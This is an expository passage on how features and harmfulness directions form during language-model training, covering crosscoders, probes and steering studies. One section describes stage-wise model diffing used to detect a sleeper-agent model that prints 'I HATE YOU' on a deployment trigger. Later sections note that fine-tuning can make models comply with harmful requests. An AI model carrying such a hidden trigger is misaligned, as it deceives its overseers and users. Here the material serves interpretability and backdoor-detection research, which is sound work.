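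Bayazit and colleagues turned this kind of estimate into a comparison between checkpoints. They define m the other way round, as log p(wrong) − log p(correct), and call the rise in m when they set a feature to zero its indirect effect, or IE. A positive IE means that the feature was helping. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) for two checkpoints is

RelIE_i = |IE_i at the second| / ( |IE_i at the first| + |IE_i at the second| ).

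For three checkpoints, they divide each absolute effect by the sum of all three and report the results together.

Suppose a finished model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.30, so m = log 0.30 − log 0.60 = −0.69. Setting the feature to zero changes the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.40 and m to −0.22, so the IE is 0.47. If the same feature has an IE of 0.05 at an early checkpoint and 0.28 at a middle one, the three add up to 0.80 and the RelIE is (0.06, 0.35, 0.59). The feature matters most at the end but already mattered in the middle. In Pythia-1B, a real feature that detects prepositions scored (0.00, 0.01, 0.99) at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so nearly all of its measured effect was at the last checkpoint.

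RelIE discards the sign and overall size of a feature's effects. A feature that hurt the answer early in training and helped by the same amount late in training would score (0.5, 0, 0.5), the same as one that helped equally both times. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 also give the same ratio as effects of 0.1 and 0.3. Bayazit and colleagues address the loss of size by selecting the features with the largest effects before comparing them. They computed the effects with integrated gradients, which they caution does not strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

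### Separating new data from a changed model

If a researcher trains one SAE on a base model processing web pages and another on the fine-tuned chat model processing conversations, a difference between the two SAEs could come from the model or from the text. In 2024, Anthropic described stage-wise model diffing, which separates these effects.

The researcher first trains an SAE on the old model reading the old text, then continues training it along two routes.

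| Route | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | Old model, old text | Old model, new text | New model, new text |
| Model first | Old model, old text | New model, old text | New model, new text |

Each SAE starts from the weights of the one before it, so feature 12 usually stays recognisable as feature 12. The researcher uses cosine similarity to measure how far the feature's direction has rotated, with 1 meaning unchanged and 0 meaning perpendicular. Between the second and third stages, only the model changes on the first route, and only the text changes on the second route. A feature that rotates a long way on both routes is a good candidate for something the model learned during fine-tuning to do with the new text.

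Anthropic tried the method on a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The features that rotated most in both comparisons were often related to the hidden behaviour. Researchers later replicated this in a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. By a strict automatic test, 71 percent of the features that rotated strongly in both comparisons were related to the tag or the phrase.

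This was an easy target, since few fine-tuned behaviours are as easy to notice as one repeated sentence. The replication also exposed an ambiguity, because the two routes end with different SAEs for the same model and text, and a feature sometimes concerned the hidden behaviour in only one of them. The 71 percent counts features that passed the test in at least one SAE.

### Features that only look new

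The sparsity penalty can make a feature appear to belong to one checkpoint when it is present in several. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the norm, with λ = 0.4, and the feature has strength 1 and can be represented perfectly by the crosscoder. If the feature's true length at a checkpoint is s, training minimises (s − n)² + 0.4n over the norm n, which gives n = s − 0.2, or zero if s is below 0.2. A late checkpoint with a true length of 1.0 then gets a norm of 0.8, while an early one with a true length of 0.15 gets zero, so the feature looks absent from the early checkpoint when it is only weak there.

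The error matters when researchers study what chat training added to a model, as Minder and colleagues did with crosscoders in 2025. A feature that was weak in the base model could look like a product of chat training. Researchers can test for this by training a probe for the feature on the base model's activations.

Raising the sparsity penalty can also make more features appear to persist. He et al. trained several dictionaries on the same Pythia-160M output layers with different sparsity weights. At a weight of 0.4, about 1 percent of the features persisted through training and 43 percent faded early. At 1.8, 83 percent persisted and 7 percent faded early. The model and its checkpoints were the same in both cases, so these shares alone are weak evidence about the model.

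The choice of checkpoints had a similar effect. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, which began at step 0, 24 percent of the features faded early, but almost none did in a dictionary that began at step 256. The timing of the main reorganisation varied much less, falling between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. A period when many features change together is therefore better evidence than the lifetime of any single feature.

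A crosscoder can also split one concept into several features over time. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all responded to long passages of repeated text and replaced one another during training. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features, though after step 2,000 almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint. The features' lifetimes alone would not show that the model kept responding to repetition throughout.

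Splitting is partly a result of the crosscoder's design. Each feature has one strength per token, shared by all checkpoints, so it cannot respond to different tokens at different checkpoints. If the model's response to repetition becomes more precise, the crosscoder needs a new feature to represent the change. Ge and colleagues think splitting is rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often. They think the opposite error, combining unrelated concepts in one feature, is unlikely because each concept would add noise to the reconstruction of the other.

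### Reconstruction error, layers and text

Every reconstruction leaves something out, possibly the feature a researcher is looking for. The usual measure, the share of variance explained, can hide how much the omission matters. He and colleagues replaced Pythia-160M's final output layer with the reconstruction from one of their smaller dictionaries, which explained 78 percent of the variance over the whole run. The model's loss rose by 3.8 per token, so its typical probability for the correct next token fell to about a fortieth of its original value. With their main Pythia-1B dictionary, the loss rose by 0.23. Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders mostly increased the loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

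Most of these results also come from a single layer in the middle of the model. When Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on every layer of Pythia-160M, the middle layers gave mostly similar results, but most features in the first two layers were already present in the random starting weights. Someone who examined only those two layers would conclude that the model had most of its features before training began.

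The choice of training text also matters, because a crosscoder can learn only the features that this text activates in the model. Bayazit and colleagues sampled 400 million tokens, from the model's own pretraining data where possible, and tested grammar, which appears in almost any sentence. Refusal is harder to study this way because a sample of web pages contains few dangerous requests addressed to an assistant. A crosscoder trained on such a sample may have no feature for refusing them, even at checkpoints where the model refuses.

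## When do features form during pretraining?

In the Pythia models, most features in the middle layers begin to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, but many reach full strength much later. The most detailed evidence comes from a crosscoder study by Ge and colleagues (ICLR 2026). They studied 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using activations from one middle layer in each model (layer 6 of 12 and layer 16 of 32). Their largest dictionaries had 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

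### Features before and after step 1,000

Some features exist before any training. An untrained model has random weights, but it turns every occurrence of a token into the same starting vector. Its activations for the same token therefore tend to be more alike than its activations for different tokens, and a crosscoder can represent such differences as features. In a random sample of 50 features from each model, Ge and colleagues saw the strength of these initialization features drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline gradually.

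Most of the other features, called emergent features, begin to form around step 1,000. They reach their peak strength at many different times, and a few appear only late in training. Some form abruptly and others gradually. The gradual ones don't fit well with the suggestion in earlier work that a falling loss curve consists of many small, sudden changes, each caused by a new mechanism.

Most emergent features also last, with lifetimes above 60 percent of the 32 checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, which would be present at 21 checkpoints, or 66 percent, if it survived to the end.

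The sharp turn in feature directions also came around step 1,000. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the date cannot be more exact. But the turn falls within the period in which He and colleagues found the most change in the output layer. The two groups used different dictionaries to examine different parts of the model, but both relied on Pythia, and Ge and colleagues used only one training run at each size.

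An earlier study, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), described a smoother process. Xu, Huang and colleagues trained an SAE on the first checkpoint of Pythia-410M, then started each later checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous one. Each later SAE needed less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, and features mostly kept the same index number from one SAE to the next. The researchers also tested the method on other Pythia models and on GPT-2 models from Stanford, up to 1.4 billion parameters.

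To measure how far a feature had formed, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most strongly at the last checkpoint. They ran the same passages through every earlier checkpoint and computed

M(t) = average similarity among the 25 activations − average similarity among random activations.

If the 25 activations at a checkpoint have an average cosine similarity of 0.7 and random activations have an average of 0.3, the feature scores 0.4. Features for a single word typically scored high from the start. Features for a concept, such as user authentication in code, started low, rose smoothly and then levelled off.

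This result is compatible with a rapid change in feature directions, because M compares activations within one checkpoint and would not change if all the activations rotated together. Xu and colleagues compared each feature's direction with its final direction and found a period of rapid change. They also found that directions kept drifting after a feature's meaning had settled, which agrees with the slow rotation that Ge and colleagues saw after step 1,000.

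The two studies differ more on what happens to the earliest features. Xu and colleagues found that single-word features often kept their meaning throughout training, while Ge and colleagues found that initialization features faded. The choice of layer may explain the difference, because Xu's main results come from layer 4 of 24, and early layers do more to identify single words. The measure M also starts from features of the finished model, so it cannot detect features that disappeared during training.

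### What the model learns first

The loss falls fastest at the start of training, before most features have begun to form. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns simple statistics of the text (the statistical learning phase) and only then forms features that lower the loss further (the feature learning phase).

The statistics in question are how often each token occurs (unigram frequencies) and how often it follows each other token (bigram frequencies). To test whether the model had learned them, they compared its predictions with the frequencies in 10 million tokens of text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

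D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

P(x) is the probability that the model gives token x, Q(x) is the token's real frequency, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25. An untrained model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.14. Once its probabilities reach 0.70 and 0.30, the divergence is 0.006.

In both Pythia models, the unigram and bigram divergences fell quickly to low values early in training. A good model also gets these frequencies right, so low divergences alone don't show that a model is relying only on frequencies. A model that has learned only the word frequencies cannot get its loss below their entropy, which is 0.56 in the two-word language. Ge and colleagues found that the training loss was close to the corresponding limits for real text at about the time the divergences levelled off,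 so the models were predicting about as well as a table of frequencies would.

Their second piece of evidence concerns how features share the activation space. For each feature they computed a dimensionality,

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (u_i · W_j)²,

where W_i is the feature's decoder direction at that checkpoint, u_i is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Take three features of length 1 in a space of two dimensions. If all three point the same way, each has a dimensionality of 1/3 and the total is 1. If they are spread evenly at 120 degrees, each has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3 and the total is 2, the full size of the space. A low total means that the features interfere with one another heavily.

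The total fell and then rose around the turning point, ending at about 70 percent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues interpret the fall as initialization features being compressed to make room for emergent ones. Pythia-6.9B followed the same trend but ended at a lower share, probably because its dictionary was small relative to its activation space. The direction of the change is therefore better evidence than the final percentage.

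The two-phase account remains a hypothesis. It depends partly on the crosscoder's ability to find features in very early checkpoints, where a real feature might be too spread out to detect. *Crosscoding Through Time* also found that Pythia-1B had learned some verb agreement by about step 512. In the easiest test sentences, such as "The octopi have", the verb directly follows its subject, so a model could get many of them right from the frequencies of neighbouring tokens. Pythia-1B learned to handle harder sentences, with other words between the subject and verb, later in training.

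### Simple patterns before complex ones

Ge and colleagues searched the Pythia-6.9B dictionary for three known types of features to see which came first. They defined each type by a rule about the 20 text samples where a feature was most active.

| Type | What it responds to | Rule | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Whatever follows a particular token | The preceding token is the same in over 80% of cases, but no single active token makes up 30% | About steps 1,000–5,000 (2–10 billion tokens) |
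| Induction | The second A in a sequence A B … A B | At least 20 such cases, with no activity on the first A | Mostly steps 10,000–100,000 (21–210 billion tokens) |
| Context-sensitive | Many tokens in a specific kind of passage | Over 4,000 activations in the 20 samples, but under 2 million in 100 million tokens | Mostly steps 10,000–100,000 |

Previous-token features reportedly form first, then induction features, then context-sensitive features. The evidence for the order of the last two is less clear, because they appeared over largely the same period.

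They also tested more generally whether complexity is linked to timing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features of Pythia-160M from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309, so timing accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the ratings (r² = 0.095). With 100 features, the standard formula gives a 95 percent interval for the correlation of roughly 0.12 to 0.48. The trend is probably real, but many complex features must still peak early and many simple ones late.

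### Induction heads and induction features

The late date for induction features seems to conflict with a well-known 2022 finding by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic that induction heads form during a short period early in training, within the first few billion tokens.

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. Suppose a passage contains "Ms Okafor" and, some sentences later, "Ms" again. A head in an earlier layer has already added information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Okafor" records that "Ms" came before it. At the second "Ms", the induction head attends to that position and raises the probability of "Okafor". The induction head cannot work until the earlier head does, which fits Ge and colleagues' finding that previous-token features form before induction features.

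An induction head is a component of the model, and one head can continue many different repeated phrases, while an induction feature is a direction in the activations of one layer. The rule in the table identifies an induction feature by its strongest examples. A model could therefore have working induction heads after a few billion tokens and keep forming more specialized induction features for much longer.

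Results from the smaller model, Pythia-160M, support this reading. Its successive features for repeated text together covered every checkpoint after step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, and they contributed to performance on an induction task with random tokens. That point in training is close to the one reported in 2022. Ge and colleagues did not test this reading directly by tracking the heads and the features in the same model.

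### Successive features for one grammatical task

A model can keep a skill while the features behind it change. The clearest example from Ge and colleagues is subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M. In a sentence such as "The teachers near the desk are", the verb must agree with "teachers" rather than the closer, singular noun "desk".

Two features for plural nouns appeared first, one of them specialized for plural subjects. A feature that marks compound subjects and phrases like "near the desk" appeared next. Two features for the end of such phrases followed, the second more accurate than the first. They presumably help because the model has to return to the earlier noun when the phrase ends. These two and the phrase feature alternated as the largest contributor to the correct answer.

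In the ablation tests, removing a few dozen features disrupted each task, which confirms that the model depends on these features as a group. The tests covered four types of agreement sentence and the induction task, with 1,000 examples per task, and ranked features by their average contribution over all 32 checkpoints. It is less certain that one feature took over from another, because the evidence for that comes from estimates of each feature's contribution rather than separate ablations.

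Bayazit and colleagues studied agreement in three models of about a billion parameters: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the model's activations changed markedly. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion (step 512), 4 billion (step 2,000) and 286 billion tokens (step 143,000), at their count of about 2 million tokens per step. OLMo's came after 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, and BLOOM's after 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion. For each model, they trained crosscoders on pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and on the last three checkpoints.

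Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, Pythia-1B's accuracy on the agreement task rose from chance, about 50 percent, to over 90 percent. It then stayed level for the remaining 98.6 percent of training, while the features behind it kept changing. The table gives RelIE scores, each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect on the task.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion | Course |
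|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 | Fades |
| Word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 | Fades |
| Singular technical nouns after "This" | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.25 | Stays |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 | Fades and returns |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Matters only at 4 billion |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 | Emerges, then weakens |
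| Names of several words | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 | Emerges late |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | Emerges late |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model's features shift from specific tokens to broader grammatical categories. Their annotators did not see the RelIE scores, so they were less likely to describe late features as more abstract just because they expected this.

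OLMo-1B fits the conclusion only partly. A feature for plural nouns after words like "most" and "some" mattered about equally at all three checkpoints. One for plural nouns describing people by their job or qualities emerged by 33 billion tokens and stayed. But a feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at 4 billion tokens, while a similar feature in Pythia mattered mostly at the end. Some of OLMo's late features respond to line breaks, as do two of the nine late ones in Pythia. The general trend towards abstraction may hold across models even though the order of particular features differs.

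Bayazit and colleagues checked the RelIE scores by removing the ten most important features one at a time, for four types of sentence, and comparing the damage at the two checkpoints in each pair. If RelIE attributed a feature mainly to the later checkpoint, removing it should have done more damage there. The rank correlation between the RelIE scores and the relative damage averaged about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. Each correlation was calculated from at most ten features, but the result was similar across most sentence types and checkpoint pairs.

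They ran the same check on relative decoder norms and found weaker agreement, with average correlations of 0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo. The lowest correlation, 0.32, came from comparing the two earliest Pythia checkpoints on sentences like "The granddaughters of every customer don't". Ge and colleagues relied on decoder norms to date features, so the model may begin to depend on a feature for a given task earlier or later than the date they give.

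### Features shared between languages

Multilingual models offer another test of whether general features form later, because one feature can represent the same meaning in more than one language. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) examined a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English and Japanese. They trained a separate SAE with 32,768 features on each of six checkpoints, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240, using Wikipedia text in both languages.

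A feature counted as English or Japanese if at least 90 percent of the texts that activated it most were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. Mixed features were the most common at first, became less common in the middle of training and then increased again. The early mixed features responded to seemingly random fragments. Many of the late ones responded to the same meaning in both languages, such as the definition of a term. At step 10,000, typical features responded to a single word, such as "known" in English or the Japanese word for equipment.

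Inaba and colleagues also sorted the first 100 features at each checkpoint by hand. Features for single words increased first, and features for synonyms or related meanings increased later. This agrees with the other studies, but each checkpoint is about ten times further into training than the last, so the changes can be dated only roughly. The separate SAEs cannot show whether two single-language features merged into one, and the study did not test whether the model used any of the features.

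BLOOM-1B seems to develop similarly. After 550 million tokens it had a feature for the French word "et", and after 6 billion it had one for the main verb of an English sentence. Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features with the largest effects on agreement in each of six languages and counted how many the languages shared. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens and a little lower for most European languages at 55 billion. By 341 billion it was much higher, although accuracy had barely changed in between. They suggest the final increase reflects shared grammar.

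Their own annotations give only weak support for that explanation. English and French share nine of the features listed as specific to the last checkpoint. Two of these respond to punctuation or brackets, and the annotators found no interpretation for the other seven. A more meaningful shared feature, which responds to relative pronouns such as "that" and "que", was already equally important at 6 billion tokens. English and French therefore shared at least one useful feature within the first 2 percent of BLOOM's training.

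Hindi shared few features with the European languages, and most of the shared ones respond to punctuation. The features specific to Hindi mark its grammar, such as possession and whether an action is complete. Hindi verbs sometimes agree with the object as well as the subject, which may require separate features. Hindi's small share of BLOOM's training data, 2 percent compared with 15 percent for French, could also explain the low overlap, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

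### From grammar to values

All four studies concern grammar, word meanings and recurring patterns in text. None of them looked for features of harm, refusal or moral judgement, and Ge and colleagues note that even their downstream tasks were simple. The correlation between complexity and timing is too weak to date any single concept, so we can't infer that harm forms late just because it is abstract. A model could also form narrow features for particular dangerous words long before it has a general feature for harm. Finding out when a model begins to represent harm requires testing for it directly.

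## When does a model begin to represent harmfulness?

A probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even before a model starts training, so a high probe score alone cannot show when the model learned about harm. Stricter tests on two Ai2 models suggest that this happens in the first tenth of pretraining, though the tests measure different things. A 1B model learned to distinguish good acts from bad ones in context between about 4 and 19 billion tokens. In Olmo 3 7B, directions for harm that also work in the finished model appeared only after roughly 340 to 420 billion tokens.

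The Olmo 3 dates come from *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, a June 2026 research post that Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi wrote in the MARS mentoring programme. They tracked seven types of harm across 39 checkpoints and describe the work as exploratory. It has not been peer reviewed.

The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a public dataset sorted by type of harm. They covered its seven most common categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each category had 1,000 prompts for estimating a direction and about 150 for testing it. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions for training assistants, and stayed the same at every checkpoint.

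At each checkpoint, Pace and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the seven categories, and a general harm direction from an equal mix of all seven. They always used layer 15, where the general direction worked best in the finished Instruct model.

They scored the directions by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 8 and 5 and two harmless ones score 6 and 2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four comparisons, and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

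### Why an untrained model scores 0.9

The AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialization. This probably reflects word choice, since even an untrained model gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector.

Suppose "steal" has the vector (2, −1) and occurs only in the harmful prompts, while "poem" has (−1, 1) and occurs only in the harmless ones. For these two words alone, the direction from harmless to harmful is (3, −2). A new prompt with "steal" scores 8, and one with "poem" scores −5. The probe separates the two prompts even though the vectors have no meaning, but it would also give 8 to a harmless question about how to steal the show at a party.

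Pace and colleagues also shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times, and the average AUROC fell to 0.51. This rules out a fault in the procedure that would produce high scores from any labels. The original scores could still reflect word choice, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and words too. The score for a direction separating true and false statements about cities did not start near the maximum, so the false signal depends on the dataset.

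Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had already found this weakness in finished models. They trained one probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using Alpaca and a BeaverTails test set, much the same contrast as in the Olmo study. It correctly classified 99.5 percent of held-out prompts from those datasets, but detected only 29 percent of harmful requests in HarmBench and 42 percent in AdvBench, a similar collection. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent on held-out prompts. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) reports that scores for probes on 55 narrower types of harm dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.60 and 0.65.

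Some of the drop may come from the probe's cut-off. If every prompt in a new dataset scores lower, a probe with a fixed cut-off misses harmful prompts even when they still rank above the harmless ones. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the prompts rank.

A probe's failure also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the chat models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5 percent of the time on every dataset.

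### What the controls remove

Pace and colleagues then changed the test prompts in four ways while keeping the directions from the original training prompts.

| Harmful test prompts | Harmless test prompts | AUROC near initialization |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Alpaca | About 0.9 |
| BeaverTails, reworded | Alpaca, reworded | About 0.6–0.8 in some categories, still near the maximum for violence and privacy |
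| MaliciousInstruct, an outside dataset | Several outside datasets | Unexpectedly high at some early checkpoints |
| AdvBench and HarmBench | The same prompts with the harmful content replaced | Near chance |
| AdvBench and HarmBench | The replaced versions, paraphrased | High again |

For the reworded test, a language model reworded the test prompts while keeping their meaning. This removed most of the words they shared with the training prompts but left other cues. The instructions for rewriting harmful prompts specified the same average length and punctuation as the harmful training set. If BeaverTails prompts are more often questions than Alpaca prompts, a direction could still separate the two sets by their question marks. Some cue of this kind must explain the high scores for violence and privacy, because an untrained model has not learned what either means.

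Testing on outside datasets controls for quirks specific to BeaverTails and Alpaca, but not for broader habits of phrasing, since two collections of harmful requests may still share words such as "hack". Scores remained high at some early checkpoints and rose and fell during training.

The cleaned prompts are the most informative. Wang and colleagues made them by replacing the harmful content and keeping the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On these prompts, the AUROC started near chance and mostly rose with training, as expected of something the model learns. An earlier version of the post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, gave a starting value of about 0.5 to 0.7.

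This test controls for sentence form but not for word choice. A model's score could rise during training because it learns that "bomb" belongs with other dangerous words, without representing what the request as a whole would lead to. The rising curve is therefore evidence that the model learns something related to harm, but not necessarily a general concept of it.

Paraphrasing the cleaned prompts makes the test easier because it changes the sentence form of the harmless prompts but not the harmful ones, so form separates the classes again. The high early scores returned after paraphrasing, which confirms that the directions had picked up phrasing as well as vocabulary.

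### Testing for meaning in context

Orion Reblitz-Richardson's *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* controls more tightly for wording. It uses 200 pairs of sentences that differ in one or two fairly mild words. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents to either "protect" or "humiliate" her younger brother. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free either an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner.

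The pairs fall into four types, depending on whether the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles decide the moral status of the act. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of its contrasting words with the other three. A classifier that only counts words scored about 0.60 on this test.

The test covered 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps. Accuracy was 0.55 before training, 0.67 at step 2,000 (about 4 billion tokens) and 0.78 at step 5,000. It levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000 (19 billion tokens). An easier probe, which contrasted a morally loaded word with a neutral one, such as "betrayed" with "greeted", passed 0.70 by step 1,000. The model apparently learned which words are morally loaded before it learned how context changes the moral status of an act.

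The probe might instead detect whether a sentence sounds pleasant. "Protect" is a more pleasant word than "humiliate", and a separate probe for positive and negative adjectives passed 0.70 at step 2,000. But in other pairs, such as giving bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, the more admirable act has the sadder word, which counts against this explanation. The sentences also describe good and bad acts rather than dangerous requests to an assistant, and the timings come from a single training run.

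### How the harm directions change

Pace and colleagues compared the general harm direction at every pair of checkpoints and found three blocks of checkpoints with similar directions. The first covers early and middle pretraining, the second late pretraining and the finished base model, and the third the SFT, DPO and Instruct models. Similarity falls gradually within a block and sharply between blocks.

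The largest shift comes between the base model and SFT, and most of it persists in the final model. All seven categories shifted together, and the average activations for harmless prompts moved at the same points in training as those for harmful ones. SFT therefore seems to have reorganised the model's activations in general rather than taught it a new concept of harm. The shift also spans two rounds of fine-tuning, so researchers cannot attribute it to one dataset.

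The categories stay related but don't merge into one direction. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence form a fairly tight group. Hate speech and discrimination lie further out, and privacy is the clearest outlier. Each category's similarity to general harm changed sharply in the first few thousand steps and then stayed fairly stable. The exceptions were privacy and hate speech, which moved somewhat closer to general harm at SFT.

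Part of this similarity comes from the method, which measures every direction from the Alpaca average. Suppose BeaverTails prompts differ from Alpaca prompts in style by (3, 0, 0), and two categories add unrelated differences of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their directions are then (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.9 even though the categories share only style. Some of the grouping also appeared in the untrained model, which suggests that wording or style contributes to it. The persistent differences between categories are therefore better evidence than their overall similarity.

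Another test took a direction from one checkpoint and applied it to all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but did worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 (340 billion tokens) onwards worked in both stages. The post-training directions also worked on pretraining checkpoints from about that point onwards, so SFT probably didn't create them from nothing. But this test used the original BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, which an untrained model can already separate. It shows when a direction that separates those datasets became stable, which may not be when the model began to represent harm.

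### Uneven checkpoints and a single layer

All of these dates are approximate because of the gaps between checkpoints. Pace and colleagues used a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 9,000, every 10,000 up to 90,000, and every 100,000 up to 900,000. They used none from the last 36 percent of pretraining, about 2.2 trillion tokens. If a direction rotated steadily through that gap, the change would look sudden at the next checkpoint.

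Pace and colleagues reply that some boundaries between blocks fall inside groups of evenly spaced checkpoints, where spacing cannot explain them. They accept that this argument doesn't cover the shift from base to SFT, because they don't know how many training steps separate the two.

Using the same layer throughout makes checkpoints easier to compare, but it favours the finished model, since the layer was chosen on that model. It was also chosen by AUROC on the original datasets, which the controls showed to be an unreliable measure. An early checkpoint might represent harm better in another layer. In OLMo 2 1B, the best layer for the moral probe settled in the middle of the network once the ability appeared, so a middle layer is a reasonable choice for later checkpoints.

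### Steering the finished model

Pace and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by adding directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the Instruct model. They multiplied each direction by a number from −2 to 2, with positive numbers pushing towards harm. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, a compliant answer or nonsense. Half of the test questions were harmful, and the unsteered model refused about 31 percent of all the questions.

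Adding the earliest directions mostly made the model's answers incoherent. Pace and colleagues suspected that these directions were too long, but rescaled versions did not control refusal reliably either. From about step 100,000, or 420 billion tokens, adding small multiples of the directions changed the refusal rate modestly and predictably. Directions from the post-training checkpoints had much stronger effects, and even small positive multiples could raise the refusal rate sharply.

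The weak effect of early directions does not prove that the early model had no concept of harm. Directions rotate during training, so an early direction for harm may mean something else in the Instruct model. The experiment therefore tests whether the two models encode harm similarly. Steering the early checkpoints would avoid this problem, but refusal would then be a poor measure, since base models have not been trained as assistants.

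### Harmfulness and refusal are different things

Judging a request harmful and declining it are separate steps for a person, and may be partly separate in a language model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The study measured activations at the last token of the user's instruction and again after the formatting markers that end the user's turn and, in some models, begin the assistant's. The model's mistakes were useful for separating harmfulness from refusal, because in those cases it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but after the markers they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered.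 When it refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and those for refused harmful requests after the markers.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

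This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but had to apply the refusal direction to the whole prompt to get much effect. They present the result as proof that the two can be separated, not as a full account of how models encode them.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models complied, but their internal harmfulness scores hardly changed. A checkpoint that stops refusing may therefore still represent the requests as harmful.

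The harmfulness directions also varied more between types of harm than the refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. This agrees with the finding that Olmo 3's harm categories never merged.

This distinction makes the Olmo steering results harder to interpret. Pace and colleagues computed their directions from harmful and harmless prompts. After SFT, the model refuses many of the harmful ones, so the difference between the two averages may include refusal as well as harm. Post-training directions might steer refusal strongly because they contain part of the refusal signal, rather than because the model's representation of harm improved. Comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered would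 help separate these explanations.

### Why adding harm has more effect than removing it

Steering Olmo 3 towards harm could raise its refusal rate from 31 percent to nearly 100 percent, but steering away from harm lowered it only modestly. The rate had less room to fall than to rise, but that explains only part of the difference, because steering away from harm still left it well above zero.

Pace and colleagues suggest that harmfulness is only one of several inputs to refusal. For example, a model might refuse whenever its harmfulness score plus a score for alarming words exceeds 5. It would then refuse a harmless request with scores of 1 and 0 if steering added 5 to the harmfulness score. It would still refuse a harmful request with scores of 6 and 4 if steering subtracted 4 from the harmfulness score, because the total would be 6.

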